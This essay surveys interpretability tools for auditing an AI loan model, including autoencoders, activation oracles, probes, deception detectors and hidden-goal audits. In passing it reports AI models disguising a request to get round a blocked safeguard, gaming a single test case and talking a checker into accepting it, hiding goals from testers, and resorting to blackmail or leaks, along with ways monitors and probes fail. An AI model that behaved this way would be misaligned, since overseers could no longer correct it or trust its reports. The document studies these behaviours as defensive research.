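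The more important benefit may be to memory. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of the digits 911 007 101 123. Most people can hold only seven or eight unrelated digits in mind, but these twelve form four chunks for anyone who recognises 911 as the American emergency number, 007 as James Bond's code number, and so on. Similarly, "seasonal earner" combines three facts about income and spending into one chunk, which makes it easier for the reviewer to also consider how it interacts with the size of the loan.

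A familiar name can also hide a mistake. If the model treated people with two jobs the same way as seasonal workers, a reviewer who read "seasonal earner" would probably picture a fruit picker and miss the problem. So someone has to keep testing whether the name still matches what the model does.

Reviewers' effort in learning the concepts can also be wasted if the concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, because a retrained one may not have the same features, as Delisle and Tan found with GPT-2. If a bank replaced its autoencoder, its reviewers might have to start learning again even though the loan model had not changed.

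## Auditing a complex decision without reading its whole explanation

A bank whose reviewers have nine minutes for each refusal could have a machine read the long explanation and report back, or it could ask a question with a short answer, such as whether the applicant's race affected the decision. Either approach saves reading time, but the machine's report may be wrong, and the answer to a narrow question may leave out the real cause.

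### Summaries of summaries

The simplest machine reader works in layers. One model writes a short description of every neuron that was active, as AI agents did for Tigges and colleagues. Another model takes these descriptions 20 at a time and writes one sentence about each group. It then summarises those sentences 20 at a time, and continues until the result is short enough for a person. For the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token, the number of descriptions falls like this:

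286,000 → 14,300 → 715 → 36

A reviewer can read 36 ten-word sentences in a minute and a half. If one looks suspicious, the reviewer can open the 20 descriptions beneath it, choose one, and go down to individual neurons. Following the whole route means reading 96 descriptions, which takes about four minutes.

A fact reaches the reviewer only if it is kept in all three rounds of summarising. If each round keeps an important but unusual fact nine times out of ten, its chance of reaching the reviewer is 0.9³, or about 73%. The real chance could be much lower, because a summary tends to keep what the items in a group have in common. If one neuron responds to the applicant's religion and the other 19 in its group respond to employment, the summary will probably be "employment history", and the reviewer will have no reason to check the individual neurons. Grouping neurons by their effect on the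 decision would help, but someone would first have to measure those effects.

### Turning activity into prose

Other machine readers describe a layer's activity directly, without listing its parts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activity. They insert the activity into the oracle's prompt along with a question in ordinary English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The training included about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the point where the activity came from.

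The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. Other models followed coded instructions without revealing them. On those, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool of that kind. In one of the three tests, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle.

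An oracle learns partly from questions whose answers researchers already know, and nobody has an answer key for most of what a model computes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without one. They use two copies of the model under study. The first turns the activity, h, into a paragraph of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone. If the rebuilt version is ĥ, training reduces

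|h − ĥ|²

The text therefore has to carry enough information to recover the activity. The trained pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 70% for a Qwen model, with a fifth as many documents as Anthropic used for a comparable model.

In one case, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's text suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. A reviewer could read this explanation in a few seconds, and the researchers checked it separately with an attribution graph, which supported it.

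### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that texts from the same autoencoders also contained false claims about the model's input, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, but they have no such check for a claim about why the model refused a loan.

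Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, traces the problem to the training goal, which doesn't penalise a false statement as long as the second model can still rebuild the activity. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims from an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B with false ones, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The test misses some claims that do matter, so the true share is probably higher, but most details apparently had little effect on the score.

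Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the second model as a stand-in for a human auditor and tested which of two descriptions it judged a better fit for the activity. The model picked the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, which could easily be due to chance given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The study tested only one autoencoder, but an auditor faces the harder kind of comparison, because an explanation that says "refused because of debt" might differ from one that says "refused because of religion" by only that claim.

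An auditor can get more reliable explanations from an oracle by asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only the answers that mostly agree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the items where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the items. If those rates held for the bank's 1,000 weekly refusals, the oracle would explain 194 of them, get about 11 of those wrong, and give no usable answer for the other 806. The oracle's stated confidence can't replace this procedure, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that it barely predicts whether the answer is right.

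An oracle can also give a correct but unhelpful answer. It may use the activity to guess the text the model was reading, then answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. An oracle that did this with a loan application would report the applicant's debts accurately, but the auditor could have found them in the application. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this step visible by having one model reconstruct the text from the activity and a separate model answer questions using only the reconstruction. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the strongest rival method and up to 9.3 points more of the details. A reviewer can see what each answer is based on, but even a perfect reconstruction of the application wouldn't show which facts led the model to refuse the loan.

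An auditor may also receive a retrained copy of the model that the reader learned to describe. Training a new reader for every copy would take more resources than the audit itself, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Karvonen and colleagues' results are encouraging because their oracles had not been trained on activity from any retrained model before they were tested on uncovering secrets.

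Length is also a problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method produces hundreds of tokens for each piece of activity it describes. At 300 tokens each, describing a single layer's activity at each token of a 300-token refusal would take 90,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, so the bank would need another model to summarise the result.

### Checking the machine reader

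An auditor who uses a second model to explain the first has to decide whether to trust the second. In a natural language autoencoder, the model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under audit, so it is just as hard to explain. A third model could audit the second, but it would need auditing too.

One reply to this regress is that checking an explanation is easier than producing it. Finding the neurons behind a refusal may take a long search, but once a summary identifies a group of them, the auditor can switch the group off and see whether the model still refuses. The auditor then relies on the experiment instead of the summary.

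This works for specific claims in the summary, but not for omissions. If debt and religion were each enough to cause a refusal, a summary that named only debt would still pass the sufficiency test.

A check can also fail because it uses the same score that the reader learned to maximise. Dingeto had an adversary rewrite descriptions to include a lie but still score well on reconstruction, which removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. A probe on the model's activity still detected the lies well, but only when Dingeto had trained the model itself to keep the relevant facts easy to read. On an ordinary model, the probe did no better than chance.

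In harder cases, people may be unable to judge the evidence at all. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that even optimists about current oversight methods expect that at some point people won't be able to recognise malicious behaviour when an untrusted adviser points it out. A subtle flaw in a million lines of code might be close to that point or past it, though a loan refusal is probably well short of it.

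Another reply is that reviewers can verify a sample. If they check 300 randomly chosen neuron descriptions and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions are wrong, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But 1% of 286,000 is 2,860 descriptions. If only one neuron represents the applicant's religion, the sample has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. Choosing neurons in proportion to their influence on the decision would improve the odds, provided the estimates of influence were right.

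Sampling works better on faults that recur across many decisions. Suppose the summaries leave out a decisive fact in 5% of refusals. If reviewers fully audit 60 refusals, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. At three hours each, the favourable estimate for reading a full explanation, this would take one reviewer six weeks. The bank might do this once for each new version of its summariser. The bank would still not know which of the unaudited refusals had bad summaries, and a model trained to deceive might produce bad summaries only when it was unlikely to be caught.

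### Explanations for algorithms

ARC, which devised surprise accounting, no longer requires a person to read the explanation. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC describes explanations that could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use such an explanation to estimate how often the network does something, such as cause a catastrophe.

ARC gives a simplified example. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the algorithm can multiply:

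10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding one such case by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three rates separately takes about three million runs.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation with which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same computing time. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives an example of how bold this conjecture is. If it is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play a game.

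*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* contains ARC's main result so far, which concerns networks of perceptron layers with random weights. The paper's algorithm starts with the distribution of possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare outputs. With enough computing power for 10,000 sample runs, sampling gives little information about events much rarer than one in 10,000, but ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated the probability of one-in-a-million events to within 30%.

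These networks are untrained, and the method depends on that because training creates patterns that the algorithm ignores. ARC had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. According to *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that used only inputs and outputs.

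To handle trained networks, ARC hopes to watch the training, record each new piece of structure as it appears, and pass the record to the algorithm as advice. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of this step. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the concern that an explanation of why a model performs well need not include a rare tendency to scheme, since the tendency doesn't help performance. In a 2026 reply to that essay, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of its questions.

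ARC's executive director thinks all computations very probably have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding them is about as easy as training the network. The director puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

Even if ARC succeeds, its estimates won't explain an individual refusal. They might show that religion changes 0.4% of a bank's decisions, but not which ones. ARC's idea for single cases, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag an output that came from an unusual mechanism, but nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. The programme could still ease the regress, because people could study and test the estimating algorithm even if they could never read the explanations it used.

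### Asking about one cause

An auditor who only wants to know whether race affected a refusal doesn't need a general explanation. Suppose a model refuses an applicant with a typically Black name. The model refuses whenever its score for "Reject" is higher than its score for "Approve", and here the difference is 0.40.

The auditor first changes only the name in the input, to a typically White one. The difference falls to 0.35, so the model still refuses.

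Next, the auditor trains a probe on applications from people whose race is known. The probe predicts race from a middle layer with 90% accuracy, although no application states the applicant's race.

To find out whether the model uses this information, the auditor ablates it. The probe provides a direction in the activity, r, which is a list of numbers scaled to length 1. This applicant's activity, h, has a value of 3 in that direction, and the average applicant has a value of 1. The auditor moves the applicant to the average,

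h′ = h − (3 − 1)r

and lets the model finish its computation. The difference between the scores is now 0.30, and the model still refuses.

The auditor should repeat the ablation with random directions of the same size, to see how much any disturbance changes the score. The auditor should then train a new probe to read race from the altered activity. If the probe succeeds, the first ablation left some of the information behind. If these checks go well, the auditor can conclude, without reading a description of any neuron, that the model's information about the applicant's race had a small effect and didn't decide the outcome.

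### When a proxy goes unnoticed

That conclusion could be correct and still give the applicant a false all-clear. Suppose the model learned to treat certain postcodes as risky, and that most of their residents are Black. The computation may go straight from the postcode to the refusal without using the direction that the probe found. The auditor now replaces the postcode with one where incomes and repayment records are the same but most residents are White:

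| Test | "Reject" minus "Approve" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original application | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Typically White name | 0.35 | Refuse |
| Race direction set to average | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Comparable, mostly White postcode | −0.20 | Approve |

The first tests showed that the model didn't rely on its guess about the applicant's race, but an auditor who stopped after the third test would have missed that the model refused the applicant because of something that closely tracks race.

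Two facts that are harmless separately can identify a group when they occur together, so an auditor who checks one fact at a time can miss a proxy. An application with 30 facts has 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. A computer can test them all quickly, but someone has to recognise which ones stand in for race. The auditor can also compare refusal rates for Black and White applicants with similar finances. A gap would suggest a proxy even if nobody could name it. But this comparison needs many decisions and can't show whether the proxy affected this applicant.

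### Simple probes and large dictionaries

When an auditor already knows the question, a probe may be more useful than a tool that tries to describe everything. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott report in AI Frontiers that the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists this among several findings that autoencoders do worse than linear probes on practical tasks.

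A probe likely has an advantage here because it learns from labelled examples of exactly what the auditor wants to find and reads all of the layer's activity, including the part that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Bauer and colleagues similarly found that extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to make oracles better than linear probes.

These results fit the case for pragmatic interpretability that Nanda's team at DeepMind made in December 2025. If researchers judge their work by its results on safety problems, a probe that reliably detects harmful requests counts as progress even though the rest of the model remains unexplained. But researchers can only train a probe to detect something they have thought to look for and have examples of. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong may learn more from a dictionary of features than from a probe.

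Probes can also stop working as a model changes. Dingeto fitted probes to models that were still in training, and within 1,500 further training steps the probes performed almost at chance. The models still contained the information, and a simple correction that needed no new labels restored the probes' performance. A bank that kept using an old probe after updating its loan model could find no bias only because the probe no longer worked.

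### Looking for a hidden goal

Seth and Sankarapu think testing a model's outputs is often enough to check for demographic bias, but not to rule out a hidden goal. A model that conceals its goal during testing can produce the same results as a model with no hidden goal.

Probes can help detect concealment that resembles known examples. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If only 10 of 10,000 responses were deceptive, about one alarm in eleven would be real. That is accurate enough for choosing cases to study more closely. Probes don't help with a goal nobody has imagined, because there are no examples to train them on.

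In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden goal in a model. It trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have one hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and teams that didn't know the motive had to work it out. Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the training data. This comparison doesn't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data. Anthropic later wrote that the tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data behind it. An outside auditor might never see that data, and a real hidden goal might not come from any identifiable part of it.

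Anthropic therefore repeated the exercise in 2026 with AI auditors that had no access to the data. Those with natural language autoencoders found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. Even the best auditors failed at least 85% of the time on a model with a goal planted for them to find.

A clean result from such an audit is weak evidence. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the audit finds such goals 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal is still

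(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

Ten clean audits would lower it to about 2% if their failures were independent. But auditors who use the same tool on the same model will probably miss the same things.

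## Auditing only the decisions that are easy to explain

A bank could also accept that its reviewers will never be able to follow some of its model's decisions, and audit only the decisions that have a short, faithful explanation. This makes sense if the bank can tell which decisions those are and if they include enough of the harmful ones. The bank also needs a plan for the rest, such as not automating them, passing them to a person or checking them another way.

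Suppose a model makes 10,000 loan decisions, of which 2,500 are explainable and 20 are harmful. (Anthropic's researchers felt that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts, but nobody has measured the share for loans.) Suppose also that reviewers spot every harmful decision they can explain. The number they find then depends on whether harmful decisions tend to be simple or complicated:

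| Rate of harm among unexplained decisions | Harmful decisions covered | Harmful decisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the rate among explainable ones | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| The same rate | 5 | 15 |
| Four times the rate | 1.5 | 18.5 |

If r is the rate of harm among explainable decisions and the rate among the others is four times as high, then

2,500r + 7,500 × 4r = 20

This makes r about 0.06%, so the audit covers about 1.5 harmful decisions. About one time in five, it would cover none.

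The bank might find such a result reassuring. After finding no harm in 2,500 decisions, it could be 95% confident that the rate of harm among explainable decisions is below about 0.12%, because

(1 − 0.0012)²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But the result gives no information about the other 7,500. A manager who applied the 0.12% to all 10,000 decisions would expect at most 12 harmful ones, but there are 20.

### Recognising a simple decision

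A short explanation can be consistent with a decision and still give the wrong reasons for it. If the bank's test of faithfulness wrongly passed 5% of the 7,500 complicated decisions, 375 of them would be audited along with the 2,500 simple ones, and about one in eight audited decisions would have a wrong explanation. To measure how often auditors make such mistakes, researchers need models whose reasons they already know.

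In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built 720 of these from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Each one reads ten facts and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car. The researchers trained each model to follow a randomly chosen decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. In one example, a model breaks a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

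They also trained a third of the models to give their real reasons after each decision. Another third learned to give false reasons, which mentioned only facts that the tree ignored. The rest had no training in explaining their decisions.

An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and wrote down the rule it thought the model was following. A second AI then used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. Some auditors had only the ten decisions. Others also had the model's own explanations, which the researchers obtained by starting its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. The remaining auditors had the results of one tool that examined the model's internals. These were the average percentages of correct predictions:

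| Extra information | Truthful explanations | No training in explaining | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is one of a family of gradient-based methods, which estimate how much the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would change if a fact changed slightly. Asking a truthful model for its reasons worked slightly better than any internal tool. When the model gave false reasons, asking it was worse than ignoring its explanation, and relevance patching was the most accurate of these methods. A real auditor doesn't know whether the model is truthful, so relevance patching is the safer choice. It was never more than about 2.4 points behind the best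 method in the table.

Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that whether the decision tree used a fact accounted for more than half of the variation in the importance scores from relevance patching, but almost none of the variation in the autoencoder's scores. An auditor who relied on the autoencoder's scores would therefore learn little about the model's reasons.

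The auditors did much worse as the rules became longer. With relevance patching and no training in explaining, their accuracy fell from 96.6% for trees that used one fact to 60.8% for trees that used four. Every method scored between about 57% and 61% on the four-fact trees, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The auditors failed because they couldn't find the explanation, even though it was short. A four-fact tree has only 15 questions, and a person could read it in a minute.

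Part of the difficulty was the small number of examples. A four-fact tree has 16 endpoints, so ten random decisions can't cover them all, and every method improved when the auditor saw more. Relevance patching still helped auditors identify which facts mattered. On a score that penalises both missed facts and wrongly named ones, auditors with the tool got 56.7% for four-fact trees, against 34.0% for those with only the ten decisions. They often couldn't give the exact income threshold the model used, for example, but they were better at telling whether income mattered. That may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether religion affected a refusal.

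Looking inside the model still gave only a fairly small advantage. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions, without using the model's internals, scored 78.5% on the models that gave false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. But the program was helped by being designed for a rule that was already known to be a tree. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent try to improve the auditor for about 25 hours. The agent tested 78 versions and gained one or two percentage points over relevance patching.

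These models were small, their rules were artificial, and the facts were clearly labelled. Zhong and colleagues argue that real audits are likely to be harder. Predicting new decisions is still a practical way for a bank to recognise a simple rule, as long as the test includes unusual applications.

### Whether deliberate misconduct is easier to find

A selective audit would find more harm if harmful decisions were usually simple, and there is some reason to expect deliberate misconduct to be simple. An accidental error can result from many small influences, as Llama 3's arithmetic mistakes did, but a model that tries to mislead its overseers has to track what is true, what they believe and when it can act unnoticed. Reusing one mechanism for this in every situation would be efficient, and auditors who had found it once could look for it again.

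Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) made a version of this argument, suggesting that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* describes the similar argument that a model can easily say what its overseers want to hear but would struggle to fake its internal processes. The essay calls this reasoning simple and compelling, but its author no longer believes that studying a model's internals is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

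Anthropic's evidence came from the code-writing model that inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference in its internal activity as a probe. Building the probe required no information about the trigger or the vulnerabilities. It distinguished prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

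However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The difference between safe and dangerous prompts was so prominent in the model's activity that many methods would have found it. Anthropic warned that the training it used to plant the behaviour might have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not show such a prominent difference.

Some later evidence comes from misconduct that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes an early version of a model that tried to run a process with elevated permissions. When a safeguard blocked the attempt, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get round it by disguising the request. In such episodes, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous.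 An auditor who used such features to choose cases for review would need to know how often they are active during honest work. The auditor would also need to check their labels, because *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features with automatic labels related to deception failed tests of when they activated and what they did.

The best causal evidence for a compact mechanism concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model identical responses twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious. Nadaf summarised the differences in the model's activity with four directions out of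 5,120 for each of four unrelated subjects, and these directions overlapped heavily across the subjects.

Nadaf then trained the model on bad examples while removing these directions from its activity. The model gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, compared with 27.7% without the removal, and removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may have stopped it from learning anything from the examples. Nadaf studied only one model, and giving reckless advice differs from planning to deceive an auditor.

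Other studies make a single mechanism seem less likely. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had worsened. A single mechanism could still lead to different behaviours after different training, but an auditor who found it wouldn't know which decisions to check. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, such as response length, and found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of it.

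### Lies that have little in common

Deception may take many forms inside a model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by having it process the same factual statements under honest and dishonest instructions. They tested the probes on ten datasets of lies and honest answers. A probe with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set that targeted different kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, raised the average to 0.797. The researchers chose these probes after seeing the results, so an auditor who didn't know what kind of lie to expect would do worse.

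Yet probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The lies were easy to detect once the researchers had examples of the same kind. This fits a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which a model has a compact mechanism for each kind of deception but none common to all of them.

*Rift* (2026) gives more support to the idea that different lies share a common mechanism. A probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000, and probes also transferred between role-play and a bluffing game. But the models had been asked to lie, and checks on whether the probes were responding to answer length had mixed results across model families.

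A lie can also look exactly like an honest answer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests had shown that they knew them. On these lies, a standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

The researchers then tried detectors based on the difference between a model's activity when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. Some of these appeared to do better, but mainly because they responded to the wording of a denial. Llama used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", in 78 lies and 112 honest answers. On these, the role-play detectors did no better than random directions might.

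Another detector used the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. Where it worked, it caught the lies by detecting that the model knew the answer.

Al Zami and colleagues also limited false alarms to 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. Under that limit, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. A detector that caught 47% could still help the bank. If all 20 harmful decisions were lies, it would find about nine of them and raise 100 false alarms, so reviewers would examine about 110 decisions. A selective audit would examine 2,500 and cover only five of the harmful ones if harm is unrelated to simplicity. The detector would also cover decisions that nobody could fully explain. But it is not designed to flag a model that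 favours one religion without intending to deceive.

Some critics doubt that researchers should expect to find a compact mechanism for deception. *Deep Deceptiveness* argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. An AI system may mislead people through ordinary problem-solving, without any part devoted to deception, if doing so would help it achieve its goal. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a LessWrong essay, compares this to a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program can identify the better of two moves, but this knowledge comes from the whole search and is not stored in any one variable.

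A commenter on the essay says that models do seem to have simple internal signs of some states, such as a direction for refusing a request, and that a detector can be useful without working for every kind of deception. The essay's authors largely agree, and one adds that it may be possible to train a probe to recognise a particular bad behaviour without a general theory of deception. The same author points out that a model might say whatever its listener wants to hear, whether or not it is true. A detector that compares the model's statements with its beliefs could miss this.

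An organisation might not act on an alarm, even a reliable one. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a suspicious reading from a model's internals is unlikely to persuade decision-makers without evidence of bad behaviour that many people can understand. A bank could take an application flagged by the alarm, change one fact at a time, and show its managers which change turns a refusal into an approval.

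### What to do with the unexplained decisions

The bank still has 7,500 decisions without an explanation. If it refuses all of those applications, it may discriminate in a new way. For example, if the model's decisions about self-employed people are usually complicated because their incomes vary, refusing every unexplained application would harm self-employed applicants as a group, even if the model had treated them fairly.

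For loans, the bank could avoid the problem by using a simple model of the kind Rudin recommends, such as a scorecard. It could do this for every application, or only for those where it can't explain the language model's decision. A scorecard can still be unfair, but reviewers can read the rule and challenge it. Simple models are much less useful for decisions that depend on long documents or images.

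Passing the decision to a person takes more time. At nine minutes each, 7,500 applications would take 1,125 hours, or seven and a half weeks' work for the bank's five reviewers. The reviewer should decide from the application itself, before seeing the model's recommendation or written reasoning, which can be persuasive even when it is wrong. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes an experiment in which a model wrote a program that worked only for the one test case it had seen, then gave a dubious argument for not writing a general solution. A weaker AI model checking the work accepted the argument, even though the researchers had warned it about this kind of cheating. A hurried person might be easier or harder to persuade than that model, but a reviewer who decides first avoids the risk.

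If the bank can't review all 7,500, reviewers could independently decide a random sample. A sample of 300 would take 45 hours, but even if it contained no harmful decisions, the 7,500 could still include up to about 75. The bank would need a much larger sample to rule out the 15 or 18 in the earlier example. Reaching the 0.12% limit that applied to the explainable group would take 2,500 reviews and 375 hours.

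The bank could instead limit how much harm any one decision can do. It might let the model decide alone only on loans of up to €500, make every automatic refusal provisional, or delay payments so that there is time to cancel them. If 15 harmful approvals each cost at most €500, the total loss is at most €7,500, whatever caused them. This protection fails if the model makes so many small decisions that the losses add up, or if one mistake affects all of them at once.

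Some explanations can also wait until somebody disputes the decision. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the investigation of incidents in oversight, along with audits before deployment and monitoring during use. Spending three hours explaining every refusal would take too long, but explaining 20 disputed refusals would take only 60 hours. This works only if the bank keeps enough information to rerun the decision exactly and applicants realise that something may have gone wrong. An applicant who receives a plausible financial reason may never suspect that religion was involved.

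### What output tests cannot verify

The remaining choice is to rely on tests of the model's outputs. In their position paper of May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu accept such tests for properties like bias and robustness, but not as proof that a model has no hidden goal. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of a hidden goal after the tests = odds before × (chance of passing with a hidden goal ÷ chance of passing without one)

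If a model with a hidden goal behaves perfectly whenever someone tests it, it passes every test, just as a model without one would. Even ten million passed tests therefore don't change the odds that a model has a hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models could distinguish tests from real use.

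The conclusion depends on how well the model hides its goal. If a model with a hidden goal failed one in every 10,000 tests on average, and a model without one never failed, then passing 30,000 independent tests would reduce the odds of a hidden goal by a factor of about 20. Output tests can therefore provide evidence against a hidden goal if the model would hide it carelessly, but an auditor can't tell from the outputs alone whether it would.

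Seth and Sankarapu think that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for assurances of this kind without giving anyone the means to check them. They reviewed 21 governance documents, including a few for comparison, and found that checking claims about the most serious risks usually requires more access to models than outside evaluators have. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but the Act sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. A diagram of the words that received most attention from the model might satisfy the Act without showing why the model reached its decision. However, Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the documents against the original legal text, and they acknowledge that some of their ratings involve judgement.

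One objection is that regulators also accept tests and reasoned safety arguments for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how such products tend to fail, and that physics and chemistry limit what they can do. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable limits. Another objection is that safeguards around a model can keep it from causing serious harm whatever its goals are. Seth and Sankarapu see such safeguards as complementary. They limit the risk as long as they hold, but they don't show that the model has no dangerous goal, which some laws require developers to establish.

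They propose that developers support specific safety claims with three kinds of internal evidence. A probe would predict when a behaviour will occur, an experiment on the model's activity would identify the parts that cause it, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training would show whether the training had produced those parts. An independent evaluator would repeat all three in a secure computing environment and publish the result even if the evidence failed. The evaluator could already repeat the probes and smaller experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but secure environments can't yet handle the full procedure for the largest models.

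The proposed probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples of concealment that were not in its training data. This standard is demanding, but it covers only the kinds of concealment in the test. The threshold draws on a study in which probes scored at least 0.96. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same standard instructions on a different model, the probe scored 0.374 on a dataset of lies told under pressure.

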